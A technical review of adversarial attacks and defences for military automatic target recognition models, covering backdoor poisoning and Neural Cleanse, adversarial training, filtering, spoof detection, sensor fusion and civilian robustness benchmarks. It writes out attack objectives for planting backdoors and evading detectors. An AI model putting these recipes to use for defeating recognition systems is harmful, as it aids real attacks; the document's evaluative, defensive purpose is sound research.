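A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model, usually by tampering with its training data. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues at three American universities, is from outside the NATO-sponsored research. It gives the example of a model that identifies any face as Bill Gates when a certain symbol is in the picture. In ATR, the trigger could be a mark on a vehicle's roof that makes a detector ignore the vehicle.

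To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to some training images and gives them a false label. Training then lowers the sum

Σ L(θ, x, y) + Σ L(θ, A(x, t), y*),

where the first part covers the honest images and the second covers the poisoned ones. A inserts the trigger t into an image, and y* is the false label. A large network can make both parts small by recognising ordinary tanks correctly and giving the false label only when the trigger appears. A test on clean images reveals nothing, because none of them contains the trigger.

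A backdoor trigger may work better in the field than a computed patch. The attacker chooses it before the model is trained, so it can be a bold shape that stays clear from a distance, without the fine detail that printed patches lose. The main difficulty is getting access to the training data. Drenkow and colleagues planted a backdoor in a common object detector, so the danger extends beyond models that give one label per image.

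Neural Cleanse searches a finished model for triggers. For each label y*, it looks for the smallest patch that turns every test image into that label:

min over m, p of Σ L(θ, (1 − m)·x + m·p, y*) + λ·Σ|m|.

Here m marks which pixels the patch replaces, p is the pattern on it, and λ sets the penalty for a large patch. Making a clean model classify every truck as a "tank" normally takes a large patch, but a small one is enough if someone has planted a small trigger for "tank" in the model.

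The method flags a label whose patch is unusually small. It calculates the median patch size and the median distance from that median, then multiplies this second figure by 1.4826 to put it on the scale of a standard deviation. A label is suspect if its patch size is more than two of these units below the median. Suppose the patches for ten labels cover 20, 80, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120 pixels. The median is 100 and the median distance is 10, so one unit is 14.8 pixels. The smallest patch is 5.4 units below the median and the next smallest is 1.3, so the method flags only the label with the 20-pixel patch.

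This arithmetic fails for some ATR models. If a model has only two labels, such as "vehicle" and "clutter", both patch sizes are always 0.67 units from the median, so the method can never flag either label. The method also has no label to search for when a backdoor makes objects vanish from a detector's output, unless the tester treats an empty list of detections as a label.

The 20% figure in the IST-190 paper is for Neural Cleanse. Guessing would be right half the time on an even mix of clean and backdoored models, so the figure probably refers to a harder task than deciding whether a model is backdoored, such as naming the planted label. Even so, a tool with that record is a poor basis for accepting a supplier's model. An attacker who expects Neural Cleanse to be used could also plant a large or scattered trigger that does not stand out by size. No such adaptive test on ATR was found.

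A defender can inspect training images for poisoning before using them. TNO researchers studying the poisoning of military object detectors found existing methods for detecting poisoned images lacking and built their own in 2025. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The network rebuilds familiar content well and unfamiliar content badly, so a large error in one slice of the image may reveal a pasted trigger. The method separated clean from poisoned images better than existing ones and needed less time and memory, but the researchers say further evaluation requires large, representative military datasets.

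Screening training images by their autoencoder reconstruction error could lower clean accuracy. A rare vehicle or an unusual camouflage net may also produce a large error, and if the defender discards those images, the ATR never learns the cases it most needs. An adaptive attacker would choose a trigger that the autoencoder reconstructs well, such as one resembling a mud stain. It is unclear whether the TNO team tested such a trigger.

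The IST-190 paper argues for securing the whole development cycle. An attacker could plant a backdoor when a developer collects images from several countries, pays a contractor to label them, starts from a network that someone else has trained, or later installs updates. TNO's tank detector began as a network that already recognised everyday objects, and whoever trains such a network could leave a backdoor in it. A digital signature can prove that nobody has altered a dataset since its owner signed it, but it can't reveal a false label that was already there. Prevention would be worthwhile even if detection tools such as Neural Cleanse were several times better.

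### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

E is the average over the training images. The attacker alters each image to maximize the loss inside the brackets, and the defender chooses the network's weights to minimize the resulting average. The software alternates between the two, running several steps of a gradient attack on each image in a batch and then adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. A ten-step attack adds ten passes through the network for each one in ordinary training, so training takes about eleven times as much computing.

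The effect is simplest in a classifier that adds up weighted pixels. The worst attack lowers the correct score by exactly ε·Σ|wᵢ|, where wᵢ is the weight of pixel i, so adversarial training favours a small Σ|wᵢ|. With ε at 0.01, the classifier with 10,000 weights of 0.01 lost 1.0 from its score, which fell from +0.5 to −0.5. Suppose training instead produces a classifier that uses only 400 pixels on the hull, each with a weight of 0.02. It scores the same tank at +0.3, and the worst attack lowers that by only 0.08, to +0.22, so it still recognises the tank. But it ignores the turret and tracks, so it will miss a tank whose hull is behind a wall, which the other classifier might have found.

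No formula gives the worst-case change to a deep network's input, and the gradient attack used in training only approximates it. A model may therefore learn to withstand that attack but not a stronger one. The protection also applies only to the kinds of change allowed in training, so a model trained against faint perturbations may not withstand patches.

Two American studies from 2020 applied the method to radar images, though Lincoln Laboratory had already trained on perturbed radar signals in 2018. In *Advanced techniques for robust SAR ATR*, Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2020) tested it against noise, phase errors and adversarial attacks. They used a ResNet18 network and both one-step and iterated gradient attacks. Majumder, a co-author, summarises this US Air Force Research Laboratory work.

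Adversarial training raised accuracy by up to 10% in extended operating conditions, which differ from those in the training data. With phase noise, it recovered up to 40% in accuracy that would otherwise have been lost. Phase noise can arise from a small error in the radar's recorded flight path. If the phase error rises and falls regularly by 0.2 radians from pulse to pulse, every bright point in the image gains a copy on each side with about a tenth of its amplitude. A broader mix of errors spreads a haze over the image.

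The two best cases concern accidental problems, so they don't measure resistance to an attacker. They are still useful to an air force, because a defence that also helps with faulty navigation data is easier to justify than one that helps only against an attack. Inkawhich and colleagues found that more complex networks gained more from the training.

The other 2020 study, by Lewis, Cai and Bullard, appears in Majumder's literature list and is probably allied national research. It aimed mainly to improve recognition of measured radar images, on which networks trained on simulated images tend to do badly, rather than to stop an attacker. The researchers hoped that adding adversarial versions of the simulated images to the training would widen the range of images a network could handle. They compared networks trained this way with ordinary ones, but the size of any improvement has not been checked.

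Later allied work considered attacks closer to those an enemy could carry out. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024), from the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory, object that earlier defences mostly train on attacks that manipulate images randomly, regardless of whether anyone could produce them in the real world. Some of the team also helped design the On-Target Scatterer Attack, which requires every added reflector to be on the vehicle.

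Their method, FACTUAL, uses contrastive learning. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, z, and training pulls the lists for related images together while pushing unrelated ones apart. In a common form, the loss for one image is

−log [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / Σₖ exp(z·zₖ/τ) ].

z⁺ is the list for a related image, such as an attacked image of the same vehicle. The sum covers all the images in the comparison, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates near lists from far ones. If the list for a T-72 with three added reflectors is close to the list for an unaltered T-72, the classifier that uses these lists is more likely to label both correctly.

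In the Chinese scatterer study, training on added scatterers helped far more against a scatterer attack than training on pixel changes did, which supports matching the training to the threat. But a defender who trains on reflectors has to guess what the enemy will build, and that training doesn't cover an attack that dims the vehicle's surface.

The clearest loss of accuracy on clean images comes from sonar, where the harbour-wall detector missed many more walls after adversarial training. The published gains for radar lack a comparable figure for clean images. A proper adaptive test would recompute the attack against the retrained weights and then try attacks that the training did not include. None of the three American radar studies is known to have done both.

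### Input filtering

A filter alters each image before the model receives it and is meant to remove the attack while preserving the target. A three-by-three median filter replaces each pixel's value with the middle value among that pixel and its eight neighbours. If an attacker has altered one of the nine, the middle value hardly changes.

A median filter can also damage a radar image. A bright point two pixels wide and two high fills at most four of the nine pixels in a three-by-three window, so the median is always dark and the filter erases the point. That point may be a reflector that an attacker added, or a corner of the real vehicle that is needed for classification. A filter works only when the alteration is finer than the details that identify the target, which may not be the case for a small vehicle several kilometres away.

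The main test of defences on ATR comes from outside NATO-sponsored research. In that Chinese radar study, smoothing stopped the finest pixel attacks but not the added scatterers. The reported attack success rates do not show how much smoothing reduces accuracy on clean images. The study also apparently did not test an adaptive attack, one designed to get around the defence, so its results may overstate how well smoothing works.

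Filtering takes little compute and requires no retraining. Its best use may be to force attackers to make coarser, more visible changes that other defences would detect more easily.

### Detection of suspicious inputs

A system can try to detect a deceptive image without altering it. One simple method uses the model's confidence, on the theory that it is often lower for deceptive images than for real ones.

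Doom, Szul and Borth (2023) report in *SATEN* that confidence values could be used to identify spoofed radar images with over 95% accuracy. With special training, a network distinguished real from spoofed images with over 99.9% accuracy and classified the vehicle type with over 99.5% accuracy. The vehicle classification result suggests that detecting spoofed images did little to reduce recognition accuracy, at least on the study's own images. The study's sponsorship is unclear.

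The confidence method relied on a known proportion of spoofed images. A tester who knows that a fifth of the images are spoofed can sensibly flag the fifth with the lowest confidence scores, but a radar operator does not know the proportion, which is probably tiny. The table gives the share of alarms that would be correct, assuming that the detector is equally accurate on real and spoofed images.

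| Spoofed images | Correct alarms at 95% accuracy | Correct alarms at 99.9% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 9% |

The detector is nearly useless for routine surveillance at 95% accuracy. It could be valuable at 99.9%, but only if it stays that accurate on images from another radar, with other vehicles and a new kind of spoofing.

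An adaptive attacker can also go after the confidence value. Low confidence often means only that the attacker stopped searching as soon as the label changed. By continuing, the attacker may reach an image that the model labels wrongly and confidently, as happened with the altered digits in Goodfellow and colleagues' early experiment. For a target label y*, the attacker would minimise

L(θ, x + δ, y*) + λ·D(x + δ),

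where D is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets how much avoiding detection matters. The two aims can conflict, so the detector may still make the attack harder. Doom and colleagues are not known to have tried such an attack, and without one the 99.9% describes only spoofed images that nobody designed to escape detection.

### Agreement between models

A system can also run several models on the same image and treat disagreement as a sign of a possible attack, because attacks that fool one model often fail on another. In the Chinese radar study, attacks with three scatterers succeeded on average 87.2% of the time against the original network and 25.7% against another. If both averages cover comparable images, the second network would have stayed correct while the first was wrong in at least 61.5% of cases.

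Even without an attack, two networks that are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, disagree on nearly one image in ten. The system then has to discard those images, ask a person or accept one of the answers. Networks trained on the same data disagree less often but are more likely to share the weakness that an attacker exploits.

An adaptive attacker can compute one pattern against all the models at once. Løkken and colleagues did this with four classifiers in their frigate study. They were investigating camouflage, not testing agreement between models as a defence, but the result is discouraging for a defender who plans to rely on four similar networks.

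Classifiers that work in different ways should be harder to fool at the same time. One 2020 study combined a learned classifier with a model-based one for inverse synthetic aperture radar and included adversarial attacks in its tests. This type of radar forms an image from the target's own rotation, such as the rolling of a ship, and can itself stay still. A model-based classifier compares the echoes with those calculated from physics for each candidate object, so it has no trained weights for an attacker to exploit. We have not checked the study's figures for accuracy under attack, or whether any of its attacks targeted the combined system.

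Whether an attack succeeds can depend on how the system weights the two classifiers. Suppose that, under attack, the learned classifier assigns 5% probability to the correct ship and 90% to a wrong one, while the model-based classifier assigns them 80% and 10%. A plain average gives the correct ship 42.5% and the wrong one 50%, so the attack succeeds. If the model-based classifier gets 60% of the weight, the correct ship scores 50% and the wrong one 42%, so the attack fails. That weighting might lower accuracy on clean data if the learned classifier is normally the better of the two. The model-based classifier is also vulnerable to a well-placed reflector, which produces a physically genuine echo.

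### A second sensor

Comparing sensors is a stronger check than comparing networks, because the attacker has to deceive two kinds of physics.

The protection gained from using several sensors can disappear if the network that combines their data doesn't limit each sensor's influence. Suppose each sensor contributes a score, and a positive total means "vehicle". The camera and the radar each give +2. A patch pushes the camera's score to −6, so the total is −4 and the system misses the vehicle, although the radar received a good echo. Limiting every sensor to between −2 and +2 produces a tie, and adding a third, unaffected sensor at +2 lets the system detect the vehicle. Two sensors can therefore reveal that something is wrong, but when they disagree, the system still has to decide which reading to use.

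Even on clean data, the limit could make the system miss a vehicle that it would otherwise have found. In fog, for example, the camera and thermal imager may give weak negative scores while the radar gives a very strong positive one, which the system would cap.

One object can deceive several sensors if it imitates or hides the features that each measures. An inflatable tank with a heater and metal reflectors can resemble a real one on a camera, a thermal imager and a radar. A real vehicle of the wrong type can also deceive all three, so agreement between sensors does not protect against a good decoy. Hiding a vehicle from several sensors is harder because the requirements can conflict. A shiny metal surface gives off little thermal radiation, which helps to conceal a warm engine, but it reflects radar strongly. A computed pattern must also keep the colours and shapes that fool the camera's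 model.

Comparing different channels of one radar is a more limited form of the same check. Inkawhich and colleagues found that using data from several polarisations, the directions in which the radio wave oscillates, always helped. A two-plate corner can turn the polarisation of an echo, while a three-plate corner hardly turns it, so a cheap reflector might fail to imitate the part of a vehicle it is meant to resemble. But a reflector on the hull appears in every channel, and an attacker who knows about the extra channels can include them in the search.

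No known allied study has tested a camera combined with a radar or thermal imager against an attack designed for both. NATO STO lists a task group on evaluating multi-sensor tracking and fusion, SET-322, but its title does not mention deception. It is reasonable to expect a second sensor to help, but without such tests the gain remains unmeasured.

### Human review

The last safeguard is a person who checks the image before anyone acts on the software's answer. This should work well against faint perturbations of camera images, because a person can still plainly see the target. It works less well on radar images, which people find hard to read, and hardly at all against a decoy built to deceive people too.

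The number of images limits human review. If a system processes 10,000 images a day and refers those that a 95% accurate detector flags as suspicious, the reviewer will receive about 500 harmless images. Checking them at 20 seconds each takes nearly three hours. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the first 400 may check the rest less carefully. Referring fewer images saves time but lets more attacks through.

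Hidden vehicles trigger no alert, so a defender can also send the reviewer a random sample of the images in which the software found nothing. A 2% sample would catch one hidden vehicle in fifty if each appeared in a single image, and more if vehicles stayed in view for many frames.

None of the attack and defence studies described so far tests human review as a defence for ATR. An adaptive test would have to use attacks that deceive the reviewer as well as the model, and Fraunhofer's work on patterns aimed at both is a step towards this. A useful trial would give trained operators a realistic workload, mix a few attacked images among thousands of ordinary ones, and count both the vehicles they recover and the correct detections they reject.

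## How the results compare with civilian findings

Civilian researchers have shared leaderboards and have spent years trying to break one another's defences, while ATR research has no public equivalent of either. The civilian findings agree with the military results on most points, but military tests have rarely included the adaptive attacks that broke many civilian defences.

### The best civilian scores

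The RobustBench leaderboard tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. An undefended network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, scored 94.8% on clean images and 0% under attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. TNO's undefended tank detector failed almost as completely at the same limit. The tasks and attacks differ, so the comparison shows only that undefended networks fail under attack.

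*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 defended models on the leaderboard with ordinary models. The table lists the most robust model on each of the four tests. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones.

| Test | Perturbation limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
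| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in total | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The total in the second row is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a total of 1.74, so a limit of 0.5 rules out most such attacks. The score in that row is higher only because the attacker is weaker.

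All four models use MeanSparse, a method from 2024, and as of 2026 the leaderboard has no newer entries. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 66% in late 2020 and rose by about nine percentage points over the next four years.

Scores also depend heavily on the perturbation limit. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ten-step adversarial training was 47% at 8/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255, which is close to chance. A training method that takes less compute scored 40% at 8/255 and 0% at 16/255.

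Even under a fixed limit, a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because someone may find a better attack. Designing an attack for each defence would take too long, so RobustBench instead restricts the kinds of model it accepts. Even without tailored attacks, four published defences on its 2020 list kept less than 2% accuracy.

### Why detector results are hard to compare

Detectors have no equivalent leaderboard, and researchers do not agree on what a perturbation limit means. In their February 2026 study, Winter and colleagues found that ε limits the total change to the image in one attack but only the change at each step in another. A third attack, OSFD, had ε set to 5 but changed pixels by up to 7 grey levels. Studies also define success differently, with one accepting a box that overlaps the object by 30% and another requiring 50%.

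One study ran four attacks on seven detectors under the same conditions, using everyday photographs. The European Defence Fund, an EU programme, paid for part of the study, so it is debatable whether it counts as civilian research.

Besides mAP, they used two scores to separate how well a detector finds objects from how well it labels them. One score merges all classes, so a wrong label does not count against the detector. The other is the share of real objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly. Comparing these scores for TNO's weakest pattern could have shown whether it mainly made the detector confuse vehicle types.

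They also found that the largest change to any pixel is a poor guide to visibility. OSFD had the smallest such change of the attacks they tested, but it scored 0.19 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that matches human judgement better. An attack with a limit of 10 grey levels scored 0.11. A pattern that meets TNO's limit of 8/255 is therefore not necessarily hard for an operator to see.

### Certified defences

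A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the prediction by more than a stated amount. Unlike measured robust accuracy, this guarantee still holds when someone invents a better attack.

According to Winter and colleagues, the first such method for detectors that works with any model and needs no retraining dates from 2020 and uses median smoothing. The system adds random noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the detector on each and takes the median of each output. If the total size of the perturbation is at most ε, the median under attack must lie between two percentiles of the outputs for the clean image:

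Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If ε is half of σ, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. Suppose a tank scores above the threshold in 75% of the noisy copies. Its 31st percentile is then above the threshold, so no perturbation of that size can hide it.

This guarantee would be little use against an attack like TNO's. With brightness measured from 0 to 1, changing every pixel of a 100 by 100 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 3.1. For ε to be half of σ, the noise would need a standard deviation of about six times the brightness range, which is too strong for any detector to find a tank.

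Other certified methods defend against patches. DetectorGuard uses a separate, robust classifier to look for objects that the detector may have missed. Its guarantee covers only hiding attacks, not decoys. ObjectSeeker masks parts of the image to remove a patch without knowing where it is. Its guarantee requires enough of the vehicle to remain visible once the mask covers the patch, so it would not help against camouflage over the whole vehicle.

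None of the military studies described earlier tested a certified defence. Winter and colleagues give no accuracy figures for these defences, and RobustBench excludes certified robustness, so it remains unclear how many more objects a system would miss when using one.

### The 2017 competition and what followed

The Johns Hopkins paper for the IST-190 symposium took denoising and adversarial training as best practice from a competition at the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). Teams submitted attacks or defences, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 images they had kept secret (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*). Kurakin and colleagues argue that this simulates real security better than a test by a defence's own developers, because both sides want to win.

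The attack that won both attack contests, described in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), changed pixels by at most 4 to 16 grey levels. It adds momentum to the iterated gradient method:

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇ₓL/‖∇ₓL‖₁, then xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α·sign(gₜ₊₁)].

Here g accumulates the gradients of earlier steps, and μ sets how much they contribute. For the contest in which any wrong label counted as a success, the team set μ to 1 and took ten steps. They computed the loss from a weighted average of the outputs of eight networks, because an image that fools all eight is more likely to fool another network.

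The winning defence appears in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). A denoiser D, itself a neural network, cleans each image before the classifier receives it. An ordinary denoiser learns to restore pixels, but the classifier can amplify the small errors that remain. The team instead trained D to minimise

|f(D(x + δ)) − f(x)|,

where f is the classifier's output. The cleaned image then has to produce nearly the same output as the original, even if some pixels differ.

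The competition tested this defence only against transferred attacks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains that the attackers could not interact with the defences and that the organisers had deliberately chosen easy images.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the denoiser and the classifier together. Because the denoiser is an ordinary network, they could calculate gradients through both and use standard projected gradient descent. With perturbations limited to 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%, and they could make the classifier output a label of their choice every time. The denoiser's developers had reported good results against white-box attacks, but the attacker in their tests did not know about the denoiser.

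They also broke a defence that replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image. The replacement step blocks the gradient, so they used an approximate gradient, and accuracy again fell to 0%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by the same two researchers and David Wagner, applied similar techniques to nine defences accepted at another leading conference and circumvented seven. Defences that hide the gradient may barely move the boundary between labels, in which case an attack computed on another model can still cross it.

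Adversarial training held up better. *CAAD 2018* (2018) describes it as the only defence that researchers had not completely broken, and most models in RobustBench's rankings are still trained this way.

These findings were public three years before the IST-190 paper appeared in 2021. Kurakin and colleagues had warned in their report on the competition that denoising fails once a white-box attacker knows about it. The IST-190 paper's advice on adversarial training therefore remains reasonable, but its advice on denoising should specify that the evidence covers only attackers who have neither the model nor a substitute that includes the denoiser.

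That condition may sometimes hold in war, since an enemy without access to the ATR is in much the same position as the 2017 contestants. But Athalye and Carlini point out that even a black-box attacker can know that a defence is in use. An enemy could then train a substitute model with its own denoiser and compute the attack against both. Denoising might still make the enemy's work harder, but an armed force should not accept a model on that basis.

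Neither recommendation had been tested in the competition against patches, one of the IST-190 paper's main subjects.

### Transfer between models

Military and civilian researchers agree that attacks can transfer and that the success rate varies widely. Kurakin and colleagues give a range from a few per cent to almost 100%.

Civilian findings suggest another reason why TNO's patterns transferred poorly between cameras. Winter and colleagues tested TOG, the method on which TNO based its attack. TOG's vanishing version reduced the mAP of the YOLOv3 model it was computed for from 79% to 17%. When they tried the same attack on a different implementation of YOLOv3, mAP fell only from 76% to 67%. Both models processed the same kind of photographs, so the attack can lose most of its effect without a change of camera. In TNO's test, the different network parameters may have mattered as much as the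 different imagery.

Newer attacks transfer much better. OSFD distorts features inside the network instead of working only on its final output. When Winter and colleagues computed it on YOLOv3, it reduced the mAP of five other detectors by between 84% and 93%. None of the military camera studies described earlier used this attack, so the failed transfers they reported are weak evidence that keeping a model secret makes it safe. OSFD takes 44 seconds per image, which makes it better suited to stored imagery than to live video.

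Winter and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that attacks transfer poorly to transformers. Two of the detectors that OSFD defeated contain transformers. The one that resisted, DINO, lost 27% of its mAP when the attack came from YOLOv3 and 40% when it came from a detector with a similar transformer. Its resistance may therefore depend partly on how different the attacker's model is from DINO. This brings the results closer to the Belgian finding that patches can transfer to transformers.

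### The cost of adversarial training

Civilian results show that defended models are clearly less accurate on clean data. Where published scores allowed it, Bunzel compared defended models with ordinary models of identical design. The defended models scored 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points lower on average, depending on the test. He also reports a 17.5-point gap for CIFAR-100 that includes approximate matches, but this seems to rest partly on a CIFAR-10 score used by mistake.

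As in the civilian research, retraining made the sonar detector worse on clean images, where it found far fewer harbour walls. The published radar results do not measure this effect. The American gains in unusual operating conditions do not contradict the civilian findings, because the American tests used data unlike the training data, while Bunzel's figures come from standard test sets.

Retraining a detector on adversarial images can cause only a small loss of accuracy on clean ones. Winter and colleagues retrained YOLOv3 on OSFD images, which lowered its clean mAP from 75.8% to 73.5% and raised its mAP under OSFD from 6.6% to 69.1%. But they apparently did not recompute the attacks against the retrained detector. It scored 73.9% on images from one of the other attacks, slightly more than on clean images, although an effective white-box attack should have lowered its score. The civilian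 study therefore seems to share a weakness with many military ones.

It does include further training on clean images only, which is a useful control. Under one mislabelling attack, this alone raised mAP from 22% to 49%, while training on that attack's images raised it to 70%. More than half of the gain came from training on more suitable photographs. Under OSFD, clean training raised mAP by less than two points. Without this control, military researchers could credit adversarial training with an improvement that ordinary training would also have produced.

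### Patches and changes of view

Nobody has compared military and civilian patches under the same conditions. Winter and colleagues left physical attacks out of their benchmark because light, camera angle and print quality are hard to standardise. The civilian patch studies they review often concern stop signs or clothing, which are usually filmed from much closer than a drone films a tank.

The failed desert trial does not necessarily contradict Woo and Lee's more successful civilian test, because Hartnett and colleagues deliberately made their trial harder than most in the literature, with greater changes in apparent size, angle and light. Lennon and colleagues note that most earlier patch research dealt with two-dimensional changes, which leave out much of what happens when a camera moves around an object.

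There is some agreement that covering the whole object is a remedy. Civilian researchers have reported that patterns covering a person's clothes can fool detectors from different angles.

### Filtering

Civilian and military tests of filtering, though limited, both show that simple processing can remove a fragile perturbation. For example, an attack by Yahn and colleagues reduced a transformer detector's mAP from 80% to 13%, but resizing the altered images to their original dimensions raised it to 67%. Smoothing had a similar effect on the finest radar perturbations.

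The difference is that civilian researchers followed up with adaptive attacks, which the radar study apparently did not.

### Real differences and weaker tests

ATR often has fewer classes than civilian benchmarks, which could make it easier to defend. The best robust accuracy is 75% on CIFAR-10 but 45% on CIFAR-100, although the two have images of the same size and equally large training sets. However, CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10, so its lower score may be due as much to scarce data as to the number of classes. ATR classes can also be more alike than those in CIFAR-10, since a T-72 resembles other tanks more than a frog resembles a lorry, and this could make ATR harder to defend.

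Scarce data is probably a disadvantage for ATR. On RobustBench's 2020 list, one network design had a robust accuracy of 66% with extra training images and 57% without them. The radar vehicle collection has about 275 training images per type, and an armed force cannot easily collect thousands of images of an enemy's newest vehicle.

Because of the physics of radar and sonar, attackers cannot control an image pixel by pixel, as civilian benchmarks allow. However, they can use a reflector to change part of the image by far more than the 8/255 per-pixel limit common in those benchmarks.

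Civilian white-box scores assume that the attacker has the model. Keeping the model secret should help the defender, though the benefit may be limited, since in Athalye and Carlini's experience defences that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box ones too. A determined enemy can also change its patterns after learning which of its vehicles were hit, an advantage the 2017 contestants lacked.

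Other apparent differences probably come from weaker military tests. The detector of spoofed radar images, for example, probably seems far ahead of civilian defences because no one is known to have tested it with an adaptive attack.
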